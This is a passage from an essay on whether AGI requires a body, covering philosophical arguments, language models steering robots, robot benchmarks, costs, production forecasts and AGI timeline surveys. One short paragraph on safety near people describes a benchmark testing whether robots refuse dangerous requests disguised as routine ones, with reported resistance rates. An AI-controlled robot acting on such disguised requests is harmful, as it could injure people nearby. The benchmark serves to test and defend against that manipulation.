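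One common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument, the "robot reply", is that a computer could understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, because its symbols would then be connected to things. Searle answered by moving the man in the room into the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms. He doesn't know this. To him they are just more symbols to look up, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. If Searle is right, giving a machine a body isn't enough to make it understand.

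Harnad thought this answer was too quick. A camera turns light into electrical signals through a physical process, not by following rules about symbols. The man in the room does only part of the robot's work, so his ignorance doesn't prove that the robot as a whole understands nothing. Harnad's view is the natural one if understanding depends on how a system is connected to the world, and Searle's is if it depends on what the system is made of.

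Most definitions of AGI don't depend on who is right, because they concern what a system can do. Searle assumed from the start that the room gives excellent answers. A company could use such a system as a translator whether or not it understood Chinese in his sense.

### Thinking with fewer senses

Chalmers argues against the idea that a mind must have had senses at some point. To refute this, he needs to show only that a "pure thinker" is possible, a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. He includes awareness of one's own body among the senses, and says his argument works equally well against the idea that thinking requires movement.

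The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna came close to describing a pure thinker, a being that can think but has no senses. He imagined a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they couldn't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. Chalmers points out that the man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses but isn't using them. Chalmers's own example is an AI that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

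Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that this is a reason to think it possible unless somebody can show what rules it out. He considers several theories that might. One is that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that all thinking partly consists of processes in the body. He says recent reviews of the research make this much more plausible for some thinking than for all of it.

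An argument from what people can imagine is never conclusive, because people can imagine impossible things. Chalmers also accepts that a pure thinker's range of thoughts would be significantly limited. He doesn't claim that language models are pure thinkers, since they have inputs and outputs, and some philosophers would count text as a kind of sense.

No known person has lived without any senses from birth, and Chalmers thinks such a person would very probably never learn to think. Even Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, could touch, taste and smell, and she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

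Less extreme cases show how much people can learn with limited senses or movement. Children with severe forms of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle disease, never walk, and some never crawl. *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy* (von Gontard, Zerres and colleagues, 2002) found that young people with the disease had normal intelligence. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a girl called Kelli, who had been blind since soon after birth. When someone told her to "look up", she reached up with her hands. She had worked out a sensible meaning for "look" from speech and touch.

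The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a more severe case in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). Madeleine was born blind and with cerebral palsy. At 60 she had never used her hands, even to read Braille, but she was eloquent and well read because other people had read to her. The sociologist Harry Collins used her case against Dreyfus, since most of her knowledge had come through language. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could be moved around in the world.

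Both points seem fair. Madeleine's case shows that a person can become highly educated with very little physical skill, but not that a person can do so without a body. These cases also concern people, whose brains evolved. A child may inherit some of what a model has to learn from scratch, so a body could matter more to a model's education than to a child's. It could also matter less, if text can make up for the lack of one.

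The variety of animal bodies makes it difficult to tie intelligence to one kind of body. Fellous and colleagues include both octopuses, which have eight flexible arms and no bones, and dolphins, which have no hands, among the animals with complex behaviour. If such different bodies can support intelligence, it does not require a humanlike one. Whether it requires a body at all is still an open question, and the best evidence on that now comes from AI.

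### What models without bodies can do

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (August 2025), Pothos and Widdows named invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness as the four ingredients, besides language, of humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They thought chatbots were currently limited by their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

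A year later, AI had made discoveries of this kind without a body. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the most famous, the work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. The model behind the Navier–Stokes work had never felt moving water or air. These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that a mind without a body can't be intelligent at all. Someone could still insist that proving a theorem isn't real thinking, but then no test could check the claim.

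The proofs are weaker evidence about whether learning requires a body. Mathematics is the subject in which a body should matter least, as Chalmers's example of the arithmetical AI suggests. The systems did not need bodies of their own to learn it, but they learned it from people, who may have needed to count on their fingers before they could write anything down.

Everyday vision might show the lack of a body more clearly. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time, their average fell to 85.8%.

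Across all 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. That makes sense, because a model that has missed an object can't find it by reasoning longer about the objects it did detect.

This shows that models have a weakness in vision, but the exam was not designed to test whether a body would fix it. Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The 73% therefore depends partly on which mistakes people chose to post. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for common sense and basic physics, where experience of handling objects would most obviously help. Counting mugs and reading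 a neon sign take good eyesight and attention, and someone who has never been able to move could do both.

Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests skills such as reading text, counting and following objects with 2,876 short questions about images. Models consistently did worse than expected on tasks that people find easy. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model failed a task involving a group of people in which a single man was looking to the right. The researchers also compared models working alone with the same models inside agent software, such as Claude Code, which lets them take many steps before answering.

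Over 387 tasks, the agent software reduced the models' misidentifications of objects or people from 181 to 147, and their misjudgements of size or distance from 137 to 105. But cases in which the models treated two things as lined up in space, when one only overlapped the other in the picture, barely changed, from 102 to 101.

A person who isn't sure whether a lamp is beside a chair or far behind it can move their head and watch which one shifts more. A body might help a system avoid misjudging such distances, either because it could move while looking or because it had learned from moving in the past. A second camera or a few seconds of video might work just as well. To find out, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, give only one of them experience of acting in the world, and compare their mistakes.

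## How far do robots lag behind software?

Robots lag well behind software, especially at handling objects, although the best robots improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. Language models can now steer a humanoid across a room and have it play a tune on a toy piano, but they rarely get a plate into a dishwasher rack. No robot has yet shown that it can reliably do ordinary housework in a stranger's home.

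### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

Moravec explained this by evolution, which Brooks later also used to argue for starting with sensing and movement. Natural selection has made these old skills so efficient that people barely notice using them, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. So how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

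Robots also lag because, in line with Dreyfus's point about know-how, people can't write down rules for skills such as buttoning a shirt. A robot has to learn these skills from examples, and the internet has plenty of worked algebra problems but almost no records of what people's fingers feel and do.

Physical tasks also involve more uncertainty, and mistakes are harder to undo. A chess program has the exact position of every piece and can try a million moves in memory before making one. A robot reaching for a mug sees only one side of it, has to estimate how heavy and slippery it is, and can't undo the mistake if it drops the mug.

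In *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, a post on the chip designer Arm's blog, Ma describes the paradox in terms of computation, with reasoning needing very little and movement needing a lot. Language models have roughly reversed this. Many robots now rely on a group of chips in a data centre for reasoning, while a small onboard computer handles movement. Movement still goes wrong more often than reasoning, so a shortage of processing power can't fully explain why robots lag behind software.

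### What runs on the robot and what runs on a server

Suppose someone asks a humanoid to put a mug in the dishwasher. A large model uses the request and the camera images to find the mug and break the job into steps. This planning may take several seconds. A second model turns a step such as "pick up the mug" into a path for the arm and hand, and updates the path as new images arrive. A controller adjusts the motors, often hundreds of times a second, using readings from sensors in the joints.

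Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. In its recent factory trial, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), a model called Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the workflow while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a controller for the fastest layer. HOVER can turn motion instructions from a vision-language-action model into motor signals.

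Delay largely determines where each part of a robot's software can run. A standing robot is roughly like a weight balanced on a stick. If nothing corrects it, a small lean grows in t seconds to roughly its starting angle times cosh(t × √(g/h)), where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height of the weight. For a weight 70 centimetres up, a lean of one degree grows to 1.07 degrees after a tenth of a second and about 21 degrees after a full second, by which time the robot is falling over.

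A message can often travel to a data centre and back in under a tenth of a second, but a large model may take several seconds to reply, and a wireless connection can drop at any time. Engineers therefore run the software that controls balance on the robot itself. Planning can tolerate a five-second delay, since a mug on a table will still be there, but a robot holding a wet glass has to adjust its grip as soon as the glass starts to slip.

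Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) summarises a study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared control of a gripper with the specialised robot model π0.5. Together they succeeded 48% of the time on a selection of tasks.

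A slow model can do more with a robot that doesn't have to balance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot in a fixed set-up. When Astra worked from what the robot could see, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. The better method still needed adjustments for delay and cost about $5 per attempt.

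In systems like these, the robot is a body for software that runs on a server. One copy of a model could be ordering a dishwasher filter while another directs a robot loading the dishwasher. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot, just as they can already use many digital tools. If the connection to the server fails, such a robot may stay upright but be unable to determine what to do next.

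### Ten simulated tasks and a car factory

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid used in the safety test described earlier. The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included adding numbers on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf and pouring water through a coffee dripper. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a new room, lighting and layout.

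GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Almost half of Astra's successes came from three tasks that it completed every time: playing the toy piano, using the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to the goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package.

The models did much worse at housework. Together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Clothes change shape as a robot lifts them, and a dish has to fit between the prongs of a rack, so both tasks involve far more contact than pressing a piano key.

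Testing on new scenes is better than repeating one scene ten times, but the 61% isn't an estimate of how often Astra would succeed in a home it had never seen. The scenes all came from the same simulator, and the models had been trained on every type of task. In a real home, cupboards stick, children leave toys on the stairs, and nobody puts the room back in order between attempts.

Tests on real robots have produced lower scores, though they used different tasks. XDOF, a company that builds robot infrastructure, gave GPT-6.2 Astra control of two-armed robots for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model could tie a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 earlier attempts.

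The best workplace result comes from Mercedes-Benz factories in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers. Google DeepMind, which supplied the models, reported a 96% success rate. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

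That is impressive for a humanoid on a working production line, but hard to judge without more detail. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the robot had to work. The result would be much more impressive over 10,000 attempts at a human pace than over 50 slow ones. The trial is also weak evidence of how the robot would perform in unfamiliar homes, because the robot did one job with a known type of part in a place that engineers had prepared.

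Google's laboratory results for the same model vary more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts and moved a hanging cup to a table in 75%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Its predecessor failed every attempt at the toolbox and dustpan tasks.

### Too few records of movement

Many robots learn from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. This is slow, and recordings made with one type of hand may not suit another.

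Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Science Robotics* in 2025. He called it a "100,000-year data gap" because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading ten trillion words at 200 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 95,000 years.

If all of the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 worked day and night, they would take more than six years to record 100,000 years of experience. This helps explain why companies are trying to collect more data. It doesn't show how much data a robot needs, because an hour of movement isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* that Apptronik opened its site in Austin, Texas, to gather real-world training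 data with Google DeepMind.

Goldberg suggested using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data while they work. Simulation is another source of data, but if the simulated friction is slightly wrong, a robot can learn a grip that fails on a real plate.

### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligence had to develop through a body, now doubts that humanoids will learn to use their hands by watching people. In "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity" (2025), he pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that video doesn't record what they detect. In an experiment he described, a person took seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it, and about four times as long with numbed fingertips.

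Brooks also argued that AI learned to handle speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record them. Nobody has an equivalent way to record touch, so collecting more video won't supply the missing touch data.

However, the person with numb fingers did eventually light the match, and robots have done better without touch than many experts expected. The designer of the household challenges told Scientific American he had thought a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras, simple grippers and more demonstrations, and he said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. These tasks are still much easier than finding a coin in a pocket, where a camera is no help.

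### Reliability and safety near people

A success rate that sounds high can be too low for a long job. If a chore has 20 steps and a robot completes each one 96% of the time, it finishes the chore without a mistake only 44% of the time. Mistakes also tend to lead to more mistakes. A robot that knocks a cup sideways may then face a situation that its training demonstrations didn't include, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong.

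A robot needs to notice when something has gone wrong and put it right. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, ranks robots from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, where a robot can cope with the open world. At level 3, a robot can follow spoken instructions through several steps but needs someone available to step in when it asks. At level 4, it works unattended and recovers from routine failures. The survey found no evidence of sustained level 4 operation across a broad range of conditions, and no general guarantee that a robot would work safely in any given home.

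Walking robots can also fall on people, a danger that software doesn't pose. A wheeled robot can stop in an emergency, but a walking one falls over if it cuts power to its motors. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, and it falls twice as far, so it lands with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, which would make it hard to use one to help someone out of bed.

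Someone could also persuade a robot to do harm. Google DeepMind has released a test of whether robots refuse dangerous requests disguised as routine ones. EconoTimes reports that the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of such manipulation, against 82% for an earlier robotics model, but Argon did not control the arms at Mercedes. A robot that refuses bad instructions can still injure someone by accident, for example by falling on them.

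### Batteries and cost

When Unitree launched the G1 in 2024, it advertised a starting price of $16,000 and a battery life of about two hours. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would take about four full batteries. The cheapest version also had no working fingers, so a robot that can handle objects costs more.

The robot's body may still cost less than the model that controls it. A $16,000 body used for 2,000 hours a year over three years costs about $2.70 an hour, before repairs and electricity. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a set of real robots. Including failed attempts, each finished task took about 30 minutes and $115 of model use, or $230 an hour. A person earning $20 an hour could work on the task for the same 30 minutes for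 $10.

### How many robots could there be by 2030?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. If that continued, annual production would quadruple each year:

| Year | Humanoids made that year |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 16,000 |
| 2026 | 64,000 |
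| 2027 | 256,000 |
| 2028 | about 1 million |
| 2029 | about 4 million |
| 2030 | about 16 million |

The total for all six years would be about 22 million machines, far fewer than the billions of people who do physical work.

Denain and Rivière doubt the trend is reliable. Doubling is easier from a few thousand robots than from a few million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than useful work. Companies that want them for work are moving cautiously. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed.

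The supply of parts is another limit. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that slow a motor's spin and increase its force to move a joint. Even if robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest types, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and production would pass that number in 2028 if the trend continued. Better hands would make the shortage worse because they need more small joints. Batteries are plentiful, but each one soon runs flat.

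Suppliers can make more reducers, and Denain and Rivière expect current expansion plans to support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, but more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Building new factories alone takes six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Their production estimates leave out robots that help to build other robots, which could speed up production later.

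The trend's figure of 16 million humanoids in 2030 is therefore possible but unlikely, even if the software improves very quickly. But manufacturers already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and a good enough model could make many of them useful for new tasks.

### One more year or more than ten?

Playground argues that progress is rapid. On its index, which combines results from many robot tests, the best model's odds of outscoring π0, a leading robot model from 2024, doubled about every five months for two years. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. General language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model designed only for robots. If the odds kept doubling every five weeks for another year, Playground calculates, the best system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, each taking about three minutes and costing $12. At the earlier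 five-month pace, it would finish about a quarter of them.

The forecast of nine in ten is based on less than three months of data. Most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart. Playground thinks their makers trained them specifically to use robots, because the models did much better than expected from their coding skills. The jump could be a one-time gain from starting to pay attention to robotics, or more gains could follow if the companies keep working on it.

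Other evidence supports the optimists. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the model had painted a very good copy. Painting suits a slow planner because the canvas stays still and the model can look at each attempt before making the next.

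In January 2026 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in real use would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, he dismissed language models as robot brains, saying that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Models built around language now lead Playground's index, which counts against that remark. It counts less against his prediction about hands, because the same models still can't load a washing machine.

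Both forecasts could be right, because Playground measures whether a robot finishes a task, while Brooks compares its hands with a person's. A robot with two clumsy grippers might pass Wozniak's coffee test within a few years, provided it could find the mugs and was allowed half an hour. Harnad's Total Turing Test requires everything a person can do, including finding that coin in a pocket, so a robot would need much better hands to pass it.

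## How much do forecast dates depend on the definition?

Adding physical ability to a definition of AGI can make the expected date later or leave it unchanged, but can't logically make it earlier. It is hard to say how much later, because researchers have rarely asked the same people about AGI both with and without a body. Published dates also differ by years, and sometimes decades, depending on who answered, when they answered and the wording of the question.

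### Metaculus's two questions

The forecasting website Metaculus lets people predict when an event will happen and combines their answers into a median date. The forecasters as a group think there is a 50% chance that the event will happen before that date.

Two of its questions are about AGI, and each requires a single system to pass all four of its tests. The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), dates from January 2020 and sets tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), dates from that August and sets harder tests that at least some people can pass.

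| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test like the one in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, with 90% accuracy | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
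| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Fourth test | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from instructions |

The prediction market Manifold reproduces the strong question's rules. The AI has to build a one-eighth scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 racing car, or something equivalent. It has to do this "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so it doesn't need a body of its own.

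One success is enough, even after many failures. The test is in some ways easier than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, because engineers can choose the room and lay out the parts. Metaculus can also settle the question without a demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system could pass all four tests, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it could.

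### How the dates have moved

In its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that the median for the strong question was about 50 years away in 2020. By early 2025, the Metaculus forecast was 4 April 2030. Since then the forecast dates for both questions have moved later and then earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question | Gap |
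|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3 years 4 months |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

In early December 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the strong question was 15 April 2030, only 11 days later than the forecast from early 2025. So the expected wait had fallen from about five years to less than three and a half.

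The median forecast for Metaculus's strong question moved more than two years earlier between the June and July 2026 listings, although the question's four tests stayed the same. That shift is about two thirds of the gap between the weak and strong questions' medians in July. Anyone comparing forecasts that use different definitions therefore needs to check that they date from the same month.

### Is the gap due to robots?

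All four tests differ between the two questions, and only one of them involves a robot, so July's gap of three years and two months can't be read as the time robots need to catch up with software.

The strong question's other tests could by themselves delay its date. A two-hour test with determined judges gives a machine many chances to slip up, and companies have little commercial reason to train a model to pass as a person. The exam questions come from the MMLU dataset, and some of its official answers are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score less than 75% in that subject.

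The weak question only counts systems trained on fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model that has learned from much of the internet has probably seen more. Forecasters may therefore be predicting when somebody will build and test a system under this limit, rather than when AI will become good enough at school mathematics.

The groups of forecasters also overlap only partly, and subtracting one median from another doesn't give the median time between two events. Metaculus could measure the effect of the robot test much better by asking the same people the strong question again without that test.

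Forecast dates from different Metaculus questions can fit together poorly. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to the weak question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the strong question, which requires an AI that can build a model car. However, only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the strong question, and medians can't strictly be added. Some forecasters may also expect a superintelligence to exist before anyone tests whether it can build the model car.

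### Is the robot test too strict?

80,000 Hours thinks that because robotics lags behind software, an AI that can do remote jobs or help with scientific research may arrive before one that can build the car required by the strong question. People who wait for that question's forecast date before preparing for the effects of the earlier AI could be too late.

The organisation also thinks the definition is too lenient because none of the tests requires long independent work or original scientific ideas. An AI could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

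Events since the review support the point about original ideas. AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 while the strong question stayed open, so that question's forecast date is a poor guide to when AI will start making discoveries. It is also not a very good guide to when useful robots will arrive, because a warehouse owner needs a robot that can handle thousands of different packages every day, and one successfully assembled model car would be weak evidence that such a robot was close.

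### The later of two dates

If a definition of AGI requires both cognitive and physical ability, the arrival date depends on which one AI gains later. For example, if AI could do every cognitive task by 2029 and every physical task by 2036, AGI would arrive in 2029 under a definition that ignores physical tasks and in 2036 under one that includes them. If AI could do the physical tasks first, including them would not change the date.

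The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of cognitive ability by 2030 and a 50% chance of physical ability by then. The chance of both can't be more than 50%, the chance of physical ability alone.

Nor can it be less than 20%. The cognitive part fails to arrive in 30% of cases and the physical part in 50%. Even if those failures never happen together, they account for only 80% of cases, which leaves 20% in which both parts arrive. In general, if the two chances are a and b, the chance of both lies between these limits:

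max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ chance of both ≤ min(a, b)

If the two events are independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change the forecaster's estimate for the other, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

Cognitive and physical ability probably won't arrive independently. The best general language models now also lead some robot tests, and an AI that could do all cognitive work could presumably help to design robots and write their software. Suppose the forecaster gives cognitive ability a 70% chance of arriving by 2030, and physical ability a 60% chance if cognitive ability has arrived by then. The chance of both rises to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Competition for money and chips could have the opposite effect, if companies neglected robots to improve their software.

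When a definition of AGI requires two abilities, taking the later of their median dates can also give a date that is too early. Suppose each ability has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 71% chance by 2036, and the two are independent. The chance that both have arrived is 25% by 2032 and about 50% by 2036, so the median for AGI is four years later than the median for either ability. If the two abilities were certain to arrive together, the median for AGI would be 2032.

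### The survey that gave both 2047 and 2116

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 responded, or 15% of those with working email addresses. In October 2025 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which gives two very different dates for what sounds like the same achievement.

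Some of the researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called "full automation of labor". Their forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

The time robots need to learn plumbing doesn't explain the 69 years between these dates, because "every task" already includes plumbing. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. For both questions, respondents also had instructions to consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

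AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest the wording and the surrounding questions may have mattered. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of a difficult example first could easily lead someone to give a later date.

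The jobs they named suggest that physical work was not their main concern. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts, sport and media (39). Construction and repair work were not in the top five.

The forecast dates also depended on how researchers were asked to answer. Half gave the year in which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success within a fixed number of years. For machines that could do every task, the researchers who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

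The gap between tasks and occupations was not peculiar to 2023. It was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022.

### Laundry before theorems

The same survey covered 39 specific tasks, and around 250 people estimated a date for each. Most of the tasks were non-physical, but a few needed a robot.

On average, the researchers expected some physical tasks to be automated before some non-physical ones. They thought a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop worker before AI could write a bestseller or find and fix a security flaw in widely used software. They expected a robot to assemble any LEGO set before AI matched the best students in the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. They also expected a machine to install the wiring in a new house before AI could write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

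Progress has mostly come in the opposite order. In 2026 AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, while robots were still struggling with laundry. The researchers had expected AI to reach a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind only after 2047. Their date for laundry may still prove right, but they underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics compared with housework.

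Their answers also contradict each other. The forecast for machines that beat people at every task came earlier than the forecasts for surgery and AI research, although both of those consist of tasks. Asking about a particular job may remind people of difficulties that they overlook when asked about something as abstract as "every task". If so, a vague definition of AGI will tend to get earlier dates than a detailed one, even when the vague definition requires more.

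By January 2026, AI Impacts had published a new analysis of the 2023 answers and a guide to its methods, but no newer wave of the survey. The 2047 and 2116 dates therefore reflect what researchers thought before the progress of the past three years.

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in 2025 and surveys the same experts repeatedly. In one result, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for how things stood in 2030. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, had made this forecast of experts' answers sound like a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected its report.

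### Forecasts for cognitive work alone

Some forecasters leave out physical work. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 people and groups, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It defines AGI as AI that could do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The forecast for Metaculus's strong question, which includes the model car, also moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. The similar pattern suggests that news about AI in general drove both kinds of forecast, since forecasts about desk work can change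 without any change in views about robots.

FutureSearch admits that its definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasts. Metaculus is a clear example, because its strong question includes a physical task and neither of its questions tests whether AI can do most cognitive jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones that require only cognitive work. One is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

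Part of that change came from faster progress, and part from a less demanding requirement. Kokotajlo had previously thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He reduced the task length to one year after seeing how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 performed. A reader who saw only the new date could not tell how much each factor contributed.

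By November the group was forecasting much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their definition requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks. They changed their forecast mainly because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

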